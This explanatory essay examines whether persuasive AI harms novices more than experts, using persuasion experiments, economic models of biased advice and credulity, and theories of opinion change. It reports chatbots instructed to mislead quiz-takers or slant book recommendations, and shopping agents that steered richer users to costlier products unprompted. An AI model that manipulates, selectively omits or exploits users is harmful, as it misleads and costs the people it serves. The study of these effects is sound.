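# Persuasive AI and the Gap Between Experts and Novices

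## What it means for AI to widen the gap between experts and novices

Persuasive AI is an AI system that someone has instructed or trained to change what a person believes, chooses or agrees to. Businesses and political campaigns use such systems to sell, advise, canvass and bargain. The person or firm on the other side of the conversation is the counterparty. Some counterparties know a great deal about the subject and others know almost nothing, and people have long worried that sellers and campaigners get more out of those who know less. The question is whether that difference is larger with AI than with human persuaders.

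Suppose two people own the same ten-year-old car with the same leaking radiator. Both write to a repair shop whose chatbot has instructions to sell the job for $510, though the going rate nearby is $365. One customer, a retired mechanic, knows that rate. The other has never paid for a radiator and guesses $200. The chatbot gives both the same pitch about original parts, a pressure test, a long guarantee and the shortcuts that cheap garages take. The mechanic now thinks a fair price might be $390, but still books the job elsewhere for $365. The novice now thinks about $480 is fair, and books at $510.

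The exchange is imaginary, but the car trouble and two of the prices come from a real experiment with human sellers. In *Repairing the Damage*, Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer (2013) had call-centre agents phone repair shops about a radiator for a 2003 Toyota Camry. Some callers cited the market price of $365, some cited an inflated $510, and some said they had no idea what the repair should cost.

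A chatbot trying to persuade someone may use some sound arguments. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts and good reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach can cite good health evidence and shame the client in the same session. Persuasive AI covers both, and it isn't always harmful. People seek out coaching and weight-loss programmes because they want someone to push them. Sound reasons don't guarantee a good result either. For example, someone may use good arguments to persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal to a child who turns out to be allergic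 to it.

### What a novice does not know

Whether someone is a novice or an expert depends on the kind of knowledge in question. Topic knowledge is knowing the facts of the subject under discussion, such as how a radiator fails or what a tax bill contains. Market knowledge is knowing prices, quality and the alternatives to the deal on offer. Persuasion knowledge is recognising an attempt to persuade, its purpose and its methods.

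A person can easily have one without the others. A hobbyist who gets parts from a friend may understand cooling systems well but not know what a garage charges. The novice in the example could have found the $365 figure online in a minute without learning what a radiator does.

The term persuasion knowledge goes back to *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, in which Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that research on persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. *The influence of prior knowledge structures on website attitudes and behavioral intentions*, by Manika, Gregory-Smith and Papagiannidis, summarises the model as containing topic knowledge, persuasion knowledge and "agent knowledge", meaning what people know about the persuader. The model has no separate category for market knowledge, which matters a good deal in a sale because a buyer who understands the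 product and recognises the sales tactics can still overpay if he does not know what other shops charge.

Experiments with AI show that people can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the other. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), regular eBook readers chose a book with the help of a chatbot. In one version, the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote titles they had picked at random. It praised those titles in superlatives and gave the others caveats or perfunctory descriptions. Regular readers presumably know something about books, yet only 22.3% of them reported noticing any bias.

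Topic knowledge did not make people more resistant to persuasion in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) either. Participants who rated themselves more experienced in physics, logic or probability answered more accurately in those fields, but they resisted the AI's arguments no better than others. People can also gain persuasion knowledge without topic knowledge. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave people a brief warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may select their facts. The warning cut belief change by about half, although it included no information about the political topics in dispute.

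### Moved, misled, worse off

A conversation with a persuader can have three results that people tend to confuse. The counterparty may be moved, which means that their beliefs or choices change in any way. They may be misled, which means that they end up further from the truth than before. Or they may be worse off, which usually means that they end up with less money than they would have had under the deal otherwise available.

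The radiator customers show how much these measures can differ. The novice's idea of a fair price moved by $280 and the mechanic's by $25. But the novice started $165 too low and finished $115 too high, so the chatbot left her slightly nearer the truth, while the mechanic started exactly right and finished $25 off. Judged by the change in accuracy, the chatbot misled only the mechanic, yet it was the novice who paid $145 too much.

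Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, designed their experiment to distinguish changing people's minds from misleading them. Participants took a quiz that paid for correct answers. Some worked alone and got 70.2% of the answers right. Others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had secret instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points where the model argued for the right answer and fell by 15.1 where it argued for the wrong one. A study that recorded only whether people went along with the model would count both as successful persuasion. The people whom the model misled also lost money because of how the quiz paid, but in a shop, being misled and losing money don't always go together, as the radiator example shows.

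All this makes it risky to read large movement among novices as a sign of gullibility. They may simply have had more to learn. A simple model of belief change makes the point:

shift = w × (m − b)

Here b is the person's starting belief, m is the position the persuader argues for, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to the message. Suppose the truth is 70 on a 0 to 100 scale and an honest AI argues for 70. The novice starts at 30, the expert starts at 60, and both give the message a weight of 0.5. The novice moves 20 points and the expert moves 5, so the novice moves four times as far even though both are equally persuadable. The gap between their beliefs halves, from 30 points to 15.

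*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI advice, found some sign of this. Participants whose own rankings were further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it. Researchers need to know each person's starting point to distinguish a larger w from a longer distance. To tell whether the movement did harm, they also need questions with a known right answer, and ideally a persuader that sometimes argues for the wrong one.

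### What "disproportionately" requires

AI harms novices disproportionately if it harms them more than it harms experts. A swindle that takes $100 from every novice and $100 from every expert harms novices, but not disproportionately. If AI persuades people who know little about a topic more than people who know a lot, statisticians call topic knowledge a moderator (or effect modifier) of AI's persuasiveness.

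Most persuasion experiments report effects in percentage points (pp). A percentage point is one step on a 0 to 100 scale, or a difference of one between two percentages. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 50%, it has gone up by 10 percentage points, which is 25% of its earlier level.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than even champion debaters, and it provides a real example of moderation. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a human or an AI. Prior knowledge of the issue was one of two traits, out of 14 tested, that moderated the AI's lead over the humans. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 points among people who knew more.

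Whether such a pattern counts as "widening" depends on the measure. In this invented example, human persuaders move novices 6 points and experts 4, and AI moves them 13 and 9:

| | Novices | Experts | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 6 pp | 4 pp | 2 pp | 1.50 |
| AI persuader | 13 pp | 9 pp | 4 pp | 1.44 |
| AI's lead | 7 pp | 5 pp | 2 pp | |

The absolute gap has doubled, but the ratio has fallen slightly because AI multiplied the effect on experts (2.25 times) a little more than the effect on novices (2.17 times). Hackenburg and colleagues report the quantity in the bottom row. A larger lead among novices always means a wider absolute gap, but the ratio can still rise, fall or stay the same.

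Whether a gap widens can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, point out that absolute and relative gaps between two populations can move in opposite directions when disease rises, or falls, in both. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, gives an example in which a treatment raises one group's outcome from 5 to 10 and another's from 15 to 20. Both gain 5, so there is no moderation on the difference scale, but there is on the ratio scale, because the first outcome doubles and the second grows by a third. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if the persuader and the person's knowledge both affect the outcome, moderation will appear on at least one of these scales. An author who picks the scale after seeing the results can therefore nearly always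 find some moderation.

The absolute gap is usually the better guide for counting votes or dollars. If each point is one extra sale per hundred customers, the human seller makes two more sales to a hundred novices than to a hundred experts, and the AI makes four more. The ratio measures only how much expertise protects against a particular persuader. In the example, expertise removes a third of the human's effect and just under a third of the AI's, so it works about as well against either. A warning that halved the AI's effect on everybody would cut the absolute gap to 2 points and leave the ratio unchanged.

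A common mistake, described in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, is to conclude that an effect differs between two groups because it is statistically significant in one and not in the other. The remedy is to test the difference directly. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* explains this approach and notes that such tests usually have low power, so they often miss real differences.

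If each of the four effects in the invented figures has a standard error of 2 points, the AI's effect on either group is clearly established. But the 4-point gap between novices and experts under AI has a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 9.5. The growth of the gap from human to AI, which is 2 points, combines the errors of all four estimates, so its interval is wider, from about −6 to 10. Distinguishing that growth from zero would take about 16 times as many participants. An experiment that finds no widening may therefore have been too small to detect it.

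A moderator is also not necessarily a cause. In another of Bulbulia's examples, childhood deprivation changes how people respond to a government programme, and education appears to moderate the response because deprivation also affects education. Knowledge could likewise appear to moderate persuasion because it is correlated with schooling, age or a habit of careful reading. If so, teaching novices the facts would not make them harder to persuade.

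### How the gap could widen, and how it could close

The most familiar way AI could widen the gap is by persuading novices more easily than experts. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, participants who rated their own expertise lower moved more towards the AI's advice, possibly because they had fewer grounds for contesting a well-organised case. That finding was exploratory, and it would not by itself show that AI widens the gap, since novices may also be more easily persuaded by human advisers.

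Sellers can also offer novices worse terms without changing their minds about anything. The evidence from human sellers is mixed. Busse and colleagues found that repair shops quoted no more, on average, to callers who said they didn't know the price than to callers who cited $365. The shops did quote more to callers who cited $510, so callers with the wrong price in mind fared worse than those with none. Women heard higher quotes than men when callers named no price, but not when they named one. The shops seem to have been guessing what each caller would accept.

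An AI seller could base such guesses on everything a customer types. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) comes close to showing this. Across 325,000 experiments, AI shopping agents inferred users' wealth from context and mostly steered richer users to more expensive products without being told to. But the agents sorted people by wealth rather than expertise, and rich customers may well be experts.

Novices may also have weaker tools. When both sides use AI agents to bargain, the side with the weaker agent gets a worse price. A person who cannot judge an agent's quality, or cannot afford a good one, may lose money this way without reading any persuasive text.

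AI can also narrow the gap by making expert advice cheap. Kanchwala (2025), in *How This Family Reduces Hospital Bill By Over 83% Using AI Chatbot*, reports an American family's account of using a chatbot to find duplicate charges in a $195,000 hospital bill, which they then got reduced to $33,000. This is only one family's story, but a billing specialist would have had much less use for the chatbot. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) describes a broader mechanism, in which AI agents let buyers investigate more firms for the same effort and ask each one more detailed questions. Buyers who know little about the market have the most to gain, provided they use the agents as much as experts do.

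The gap could also close for a bad reason, which is that knowledge no longer protects people from being misled. This would happen if AI could argue physicists out of correct answers in physics as easily as it can anyone else.

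## What economics predicts when one side knows more

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not. It can harm the less informed side even when nobody cheats. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars, whose owners know more about their quality than buyers do. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $20,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to a buyer, who would therefore overpay by $2,500 on average. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then won't sell. At $6,000, the average car for sale is worth only $4,500 to a buyer. Buyers would overpay on average at any price,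 so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

These buyers know nothing about any particular car, but they understand why someone might want to sell one. This makes them suspicious, which keeps them from overpaying but also from getting the good cars. Persuasion plays no part here, because the sellers never get to say anything a buyer would believe.

### Advice from someone with an interest

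In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) model a sender who learns something and sends a message to a receiver. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk because it has no direct effect on either side's payoff and the receiver cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

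The standard example uses a true value, x, that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For instance, x could be the condition of a used boat, which a broker knows and a buyer has to estimate. The buyer wants the estimate, y, to equal x and loses (y − x)² when it doesn't. The broker wants y to equal x + b and loses (y − x − b)², where b measures the conflict of interest. If b is 0.05, the broker wants the buyer to think the boat is slightly better than it is.

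The broker can't just report x. If the buyer believed exact figures, the broker would add 0.05 to each of them. The buyer would expect that and subtract it, and the broker would then add more. The buyer can still believe vague words, provided that the broker never gains by choosing the wrong one. When x is on the border between "poor" and "fair", the broker must be indifferent between the two words, so his preferred estimate has to lie halfway between the buyer's estimates on hearing each word. Those estimates are the midpoints of the two ranges. It follows that each range is 4b wider than the one below it.

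With b = 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the last. Three ranges fit on the scale if the lowest is about 0.13 wide, which puts the cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges don't fit, because the extra widths alone (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6) come to 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long. In general, the extra widths of N ranges add up to 2N(N−1)b, so the most messages the broker can convey is the largest N that keeps this sum below 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which conveys no information.

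"Good" covers more than half the scale here and "poor" covers about an eighth, so praise from an interested party is much less informative than criticism. But the praise does not deceive buyers on average, because a buyer who hears "good" estimates 0.73, the average condition of the boats that get that word. The buyer's typical error is 0.13, against 0.29 with no message. The vagueness also hurts the broker, who would do better if he could commit to telling the truth.

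A buyer who knows the broker's interest is safe from being misled, even without topic knowledge. Knowing that interest is a kind of persuasion knowledge. The buyer can still lose money, because knowing that advice is slanted doesn't give him the information the broker held back.

Estate agents show how much that can cost. If an agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price, holding out for another $10,000 earns her $150 and may take weeks of further viewings, so it makes sense for her to tell the client that the current offer is a good one. When she sells her own home, she keeps the whole $10,000. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared these two kinds of sale, controlling for observable differences. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, that is $11,100, or nearly $1,200 for each extra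 day. The gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients.

Some of the 3.7% difference may have other causes. Agents may be more patient than most sellers, or may keep their homes in better repair in ways that sales records miss. The result also doesn't show that clients are gullible. A client may know that the agent wants a quick sale but lack the market knowledge to tell whether $300,000 is a good offer.

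### Receivers who take messages at face value

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, asked what changes if some receivers are credulous, meaning they believe a message without allowing for the sender's interest. In their main example, a stock analyst addresses a market and cares about the average response. Suppose she wants investors to value a share at $3 more than it is worth, and 30% of them are credulous. She overstates its value by $10. The credulous investors overvalue the share by $10, and the others subtract the $10 and value it correctly, so the average valuation is $3 too high, as she wanted.

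If only 10% are credulous, she overstates by $30. The exaggeration equals her bias divided by the credulous share, so the fewer credulous investors there are, the more each of them is misled. This holds only if there is no upper limit on what she can claim. On a five-star scale, the analyst can't rate any share above five stars, so even sophisticated investors can no longer tell the best shares apart.

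Credulity also affects whether the sender's employer wants to remove its own conflict of interest. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a firm would want to, because the conflict only makes its advice less useful. When customers are credulous, the conflict can be profitable, and Kartik and colleagues suggest this as a reason for regulators to force banks to separate research from dealmaking.

A simplified model, which is not theirs, makes it easier to see the part that costs play. A seller exaggerates the worth of a product by k dollars. A share a of customers is credulous and overpays by k. The rest recognise the exaggeration, whatever its size, and subtract it. Exaggerating costs the seller (c/2)k² per customer, because bigger exaggerations take more work and carry more risk. The seller's net gain per customer is

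a × k − (c/2) × k²

If a is the share of customers who are credulous and k is the number of dollars by which the seller exaggerates the product's value, one more dollar of exaggeration brings in an average of a dollars per customer and costs ck, where c sets how fast that cost rises. The seller exaggerates until the two are equal, at k = a/c. With a = 0.3 and c = 0.01, k is 30, so credulous customers overpay by $30 and sophisticated ones pay what the product is worth. If c halves to 0.005, credulous customers overpay by $60 and sophisticated ones still lose nothing.

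In this model, unlike in the analyst's case, the seller exaggerates less when a smaller share of customers is credulous, so teaching some customers to be sceptical helps the rest. The difference arises because the model assumes the seller wants as much money as possible from each customer, while the analyst wants to move an average by a fixed amount. A shop probably resembles the seller, and someone trying to lift a share price resembles the analyst.

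The other assumption is that sophisticated customers can see how large the exaggeration is. If they could only subtract the exaggeration they expected, an unexpected extra dollar would fool them too. The seller would then raise k to 1/c, which is $100. Credulous customers would overpay by $100, and the seller would spend $50 per customer on exaggeration to gain $30. She couldn't gain by stopping, because sophisticated customers would subtract $100 from an honest claim too. Kartik and colleagues describe a similar trap in which lying is costly, every receiver is sophisticated, and senders exaggerate even though they fool nobody.

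Persuasive AI could plausibly lower c. Kartik and colleagues mention that misreporting can be costly because of legal penalties, moral constraints and the expense of fabricating evidence. A chatbot can produce a detailed case for almost any claim in seconds, and a business that uses one does not have to find staff willing to mislead customers.

But c is the cost of exaggerating more, and a cheaper conversation does not necessarily lower it. A shop that replaces its sales staff with a chatbot saves the same wages whether it exaggerates by $30 or not at all, so the saving does not change c. Some costs of exaggerating may even rise. The chatbot leaves a transcript of everything it told each customer, a single written instruction to mislead could be evidence in thousands of complaints, and some models may refuse to make false claims. The claim that AI will make credulous customers lose more is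 therefore a conjecture, and whether it holds depends on which of these costs changes most.

### Small investors and slanted ratings

Stock ratings provide a test of whether real people allow for the exaggeration. Analysts at brokerage firms rate shares from "strong sell" to "strong buy" and have several reasons to be generous. Buy ratings generate more trading than sell ratings, and company managers may stop talking to analysts who rate their shares poorly. Some analysts are also "affiliated", meaning their bank earns fees from issuing the company's securities.

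Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, matched ratings with trades on the New York Stock Exchange, mainly from 1994 to 2001. Fewer than 5% of the ratings were "sell" or "strong sell". They treated trades below $20,000 as the work of individuals and trades above $50,000 as the work of institutions, and left out those in between. For each group they measured whether buyers or sellers were pushing harder on the day of a rating and the next trading day, compared with what was normal for that company in that year. Ratings by unaffiliated analysts produced these reactions:

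| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders behaved as if every favourable rating were one step too high, while small traders followed the ratings as given. When the analyst was affiliated, large traders discounted "buy" and "strong buy" further, but small traders did not.

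Small traders may not have known which analysts were affiliated, since finding out takes some effort, but Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that this can't be the whole explanation. Anyone who follows ratings can notice that hardly any are negative, yet small traders still took "hold" literally. They also showed no unusual reaction to ratings from firms that never issue securities for companies, even though those firms are easy to identify and their ratings were the least inflated.

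Over a year, a portfolio that bought and sold exactly as affiliated analysts advised underperformed the market by 17.8%, and one that followed unaffiliated analysts underperformed it by 4.5%. Large trades earned 4 to 5 percentage points a year more than small trades. Competition among analysts did not solve the problem, since affiliated analysts inflated their ratings more when more analysts covered a company.

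This is good evidence that the same slanted message can cost one group more than another. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because the size of a trade is only a rough guide to what the trader knows. Institutions have research staff, so they may have reacted less partly because they learned less from the ratings. The analysts also published one rating for everybody, whereas a chatbot can adjust its pitch to an individual.

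### What people make of silence

Sellers can also mislead by leaving things out. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which lying costs nothing, with an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Models with costly lying fall between the two. When lying is costly enough, the sender's only real choice is whether to disclose what they know.

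In theory, buyers should then be able to infer bad news from a seller's silence. Suppose an inspector grades used cars from 1 to 5, and sellers can show or hide the certificate but cannot forge it. If every seller hid it, buyers would assume an average car, a 3, so the owners of 4s and 5s would show theirs. The cars still hidden would then average 2, so the owners of 3s would show theirs as well. That would lower the average to 1.5, and the owners of 2s would do the same. In the end, only the 1s stay hidden, and every buyer knows it. A novice in this market can be as safe as a mechanic if she knows that the certificate exists and considers why the seller hasn't shown it.

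Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game of this kind. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much the senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

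In the car example, if buyers assume that a car with no certificate is a 2.5, owners of 1s and 2s do better by staying silent. If the two grades are equally common, the silent cars average 1.5, a full grade below what buyers assume. Sellers who correctly expect buyers to make this mistake have no reason to behave differently.

The role of feedback suggests that experts will often do better, though the experiment did not compare experts with novices. A dealer who buys cars every week will learn what a missing certificate means sooner than a family that buys one every ten years. Omissions may also be harder to notice in conversation than on a form, where a blank space is visible. A chatbot can talk fluently about a car without mentioning the gearbox, and only someone who knows to ask about gearboxes will notice. The eBook chatbot that Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested gave perfunctory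 descriptions of the titles it was not promoting, and few shoppers noticed any bias.

### When experts protect novices, and when they live off them

Experts can protect novices without meaning to. In the radiator example, suppose the repair costs the shop $300 and the shop must post one price for everyone, either the going rate of $365 or $510. Customers who know the market will go elsewhere at $510, while novices pay whatever the shop asks. The shop can therefore earn $65 from every customer or $210 from the novices alone. If informed customers make up more than about 69% of the total, the lower price earns more, so novices get the fair price even though they don't know it is fair.

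Economists call this a search externality. Salop and Stiglitz analysed a version of it in 1977, in which some buyers don't find it worthwhile to learn which shops are cheap. When enough buyers are informed, every shop charges the low price. When fewer are, expensive shops can survive alongside cheap ones because uninformed customers happen to walk in.

In other markets, novices subsidize experts instead. Gabaix and Laibson described the mechanism in a 2006 model of products with hidden extras. Suppose an oil change costs a garage $40 to perform. The garage also offers a useless $60 "engine flush" that costs it nothing. Half the customers are novices who buy the flush, and the other half are experts who decline it. The flush brings in $30 per customer on average, so competition drives the advertised price of the oil change down to $10. Experts pay $10, which is $30 below cost, and novices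 pay $70 in total.

An honest garage that charges $40 would not win novices over by spending money to teach them that the flush is useless. A novice who believes the explanation can go to the first garage, pay $10 and decline the flush. Experts have no reason to complain about the flush either, because they would lose their cheap oil change if it disappeared.

Teaching only some of the novices makes the rest worse off in this example. If the share of customers who buy the flush falls from a half to a quarter, the price of the oil change rises to $25 and the remaining novices pay $85 in total. Better persuasion widens the gap between what experts and novices pay. If a chatbot could get novices to pay $80 for the flush, with half the customers still buying it, competition would make the oil change free, so experts would pay nothing while novices paid $80.

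### Why tailored offers could remove the protection

The radiator shop's informed customers protect its novices only because the shop charges everyone the same. If it can tell customers apart, it can offer the mechanic $365 and the novice $510. With 80% of customers informed, the shop's choices look like this:

| Pricing | Novice pays | Informed customer | Shop's profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
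| $365 for everyone | $365 | Pays $365 | $65 |
| $510 for everyone | $510 | Goes elsewhere | $42 |
| Tailored | $510 | Pays $365 | $94 |

Tailoring raises the shop's profit by about 45%, and all of the increase comes from the novices. Having more experts among the customers would no longer help the novices, since the shop can overcharge a novice without risking the loss of an expert.

The shop can tailor its prices using only an estimate of how likely each customer is to be informed. Under a single price, it charged $365 if more than 69% of its customers were informed. With tailoring, it applies the same threshold to each person. A customer who seems 90% likely to know the going rate gets the low price, and one who seems 60% likely gets the high one. Asking what a radiator does could move someone from the first group to the second. An expert who happens to write like a novice can still reject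 the high quote because she knows the going rate, which a real novice doesn't.

A chatbot can learn a lot about what a customer knows from a few questions, and can do so in every conversation. It can also tailor an offer without changing a price. A rule requiring uniform prices would not stop a shop from having its chatbot recommend an unnecessary water pump only to people who seem unlikely to question it.

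The argument extends models of uniform pricing to AI sellers, and it is weaker where novices compare offers. In the oil-change market, tailoring could even help novices. If every garage could spot the customers who buy the flush, garages would compete for them by cutting the advertised price further, until the oil change was free and came with a $20 voucher. A novice would then pay $60 for the flush and get $20 back, for a total of $40. Experts would also pay $40, because garages would stop offering them $10 oil changes. The radiator market differs because novices there accept the first quote instead of comparing advertised prices. AI agents that collect quotes for buyers could therefore restore some of the protection that tailoring removes.

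Human sellers do not always exploit customers who admit ignorance as fully as the model predicts. The repair shops that Busse and colleagues telephoned did not, on average, quote higher prices to such callers, perhaps because the people answering were unsure what a caller would accept, or were reluctant to take advantage.

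## Why knowledge may or may not protect people from persuasion

The economic models assume that some customers believe a seller and others allow for the seller's interest. They do not explain why a person falls into one group or the other, or whether knowing the subject helps. Psychologists and political scientists have offered many explanations, and *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) describes the resulting literature as fragmented, with few findings that generalise. Four accounts make fairly clear but partly conflicting predictions about experts and novices.

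### Weighing the message as evidence

The simplest account, rational updating, treats a persuasive message as evidence. A reasonable person weighs it against what she already believes, and the more certain she was beforehand, the less she moves. Statisticians express certainty as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. If one person's guesses at the cost of a new tram line are typically off by $100 million and another's by $200 million, the first person's guesses have four times the precision. Precision determines w, the weight a person gives to a message, which is also the share of the distance she moves towards it:

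w = message precision ÷ total precision

Total precision is the message's precision plus that of the starting belief.

If the message has a precision of 1, a novice whose starting belief also has a precision of 1 moves half the distance to the message's estimate, and an expert whose starting belief has a precision of 4 moves a fifth of the distance. If both expect the tram line to cost $400 million and a chatbot argues for $500 million, the novice ends up at $450 million and the expert at $420 million.

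If the chatbot is as reliable as the novice thinks, she is right to move halfway toward its view, and ignoring it would waste good information. She goes wrong only if she overrates the chatbot, which the expert can do too.

Experts may also lose as much accuracy as novices, even when they are harder to persuade, because their estimates can start further from a false claim. Suppose the line will cost $700 million, as the expert believes, and the chatbot argues for $200 million. The expert moves a fifth of the $500 million gap, and the novice, who starts at $400 million, moves half of a $200 million gap. Both estimates end up $100 million further from the true cost.

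The formula also gives a surprising answer to the question of whether AI widens the gap. A more convincing persuader is one whose messages seem more precise. For the same novice and expert, the shares of the distance they move are:

| Apparent precision of message | Novice | Expert | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 22 pp | 3.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 33 pp | 2.0 |
| 16 | 94% | 80% | 14 pp | 1.2 |

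The absolute gap grows until the message's precision reaches 2 and then shrinks, while the ratio falls throughout. An AI that seems somewhat more reliable than a human persuader could therefore widen the absolute gap, while one that seems vastly more reliable could nearly close it, because it would persuade the expert too.

Survey error makes it hard to test whether knowledge protects people from persuasion. *Messages received*, an analysis of opinion change during the 1980 US presidential campaign, found that correcting for measurement error made people's earlier opinions look much more stable. To explain the remaining changes, the new information had to be about three times as distinctive as researchers had generally assumed. If novices answer less consistently, some of their apparent opinion change is measurement error. A control group that hears no message helps because its members' answers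 also vary.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

A message can't persuade people who never notice it. Philip Converse used this point in his 1962 work on election campaigns to explain why moderately sophisticated voters are sometimes the easiest to persuade. According to *Bringing Converse Back In* (1990), he argued that these voters pay enough attention to hear a good deal of campaigning but lack the sophistication to resist it. The psychologist William McGuire worked on a similar two-step account in 1968, and the political scientist John Zaller combined both men's ideas in a general model of public opinion in 1992.

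In Zaller's model, people who follow politics closely are more likely to receive a message, which means both encountering and understanding it. They are also more likely to reject it if it conflicts with their existing loyalties. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. With invented figures for a message that most people would be inclined to resist:

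| Political awareness | Receives | Accepts if received | Changes view | Changes view if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.10 |

When the message goes out through the news or advertising, the middle group moves most. Zaller did not test the last column, which is an inference from the model. A chatbot has the person's attention and can rephrase whatever she does not follow. If that raises reception to 1 for everybody, the least informed move most, by a wide margin. Even if everyone in the middle group receives the message, the least informed move more than that group once their own reception passes 0.625.

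A human canvasser on the doorstep can hold people's attention too, so this effect comes from conversation in general, not specifically from AI. But AI makes these conversations cheaper, so a campaign that could afford to send canvassers to a few thousand homes could offer a chatbot to every voter. People who ignore politics can also ignore a chatbot, though, whereas participants in an experiment have agreed to read what it writes. Experiments may therefore overstate how much a real campaign would persuade uninformed people.

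The acceptance figures are also open to question. *Tests of the one-message model* (Zaller, 1992) argues that the pattern of opinion change depends on how intense a message is and whether the issue is familiar. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) explains that even the least aware people should receive an intense, familiar message and see how it fits their values. A chatbot might therefore meet resistance from everyone on a long-debated issue such as abortion, but uninformed people would have much less to resist it with on a technical question about pension rules.

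Dobrzynska and Blais tested the model on the 1988 Canadian election, which centered on a proposed free trade agreement with the United States, using interviews with about 80 voters a day for 47 days. Reception worked roughly as Zaller expected, since 65% of the most politically aware third knew where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. Acceptance did not work as he expected, because among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion of the agreement to their general loyalties. If awareness really makes so little difference to acceptance, putting everyone in a conversation would move novices and experts about equally.

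One election can't settle the matter, and Dobrzynska and Blais admit that their result depends on how they classified the campaign. They consider this a weakness of the theory, because almost any pattern will fit if researchers can decide afterwards how intense and familiar the messages were. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), Zaller maintained that the core model was sound but said that his book had understated the opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape.

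This kind of resistance does not necessarily keep people closer to the truth. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the theory's axioms, states that people resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions if they know enough to notice the conflict. A well-informed partisan will therefore reject unwelcome claims just as readily when they are true. Zaller's 2012 article reports that among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. No obvious logic connects the two issues, so Zaller suspected that many well-informed people were following their party.

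### Spotting the motive

Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model gives more weight to what people know about the persuader. Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* describes the model's "change-of-meaning principle", the idea that people respond differently to an action once they recognise it as a tactic. For example, a buyer who hears from a car dealer that another customer is interested will treat the remark as useful news unless they recognise it as a familiar trick.

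Noticing a persuader's motives could matter more than knowing the topic. Suppose the right answer to some question is 50, an expert and a novice both start there, and a chatbot with an interest in exaggerating argues for 70. The expert suspects nothing, gives the message a weight of 0.2 and moves to 54. The novice gives it a weight of 0.5, but she notices the chatbot's interest and correctly subtracts 20 points of exaggeration, so she treats the message as an argument for 50 and stays there.

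Topic knowledge may still help indirectly. The course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* summarise work by Campbell and Kirmani, who found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend partly on how much spare mental capacity they have. A novice who is struggling to follow an explanation of mortgage rates has little attention left to wonder why the chatbot keeps mentioning one lender. But according to Xing's notes, people rely more on persuasion knowledge when they know little about the topic, so some novices may make up for their ignorance with suspicion.

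People learn to recognise persuasion tactics largely by encountering them, and they keep learning as adults because marketers keep inventing new ones. Few people have had much practice with a persuader that can answer every objection immediately and continue the conversation indefinitely. A physicist discussing physics with a chatbot may therefore be as inexperienced as anyone else at recognising its methods.

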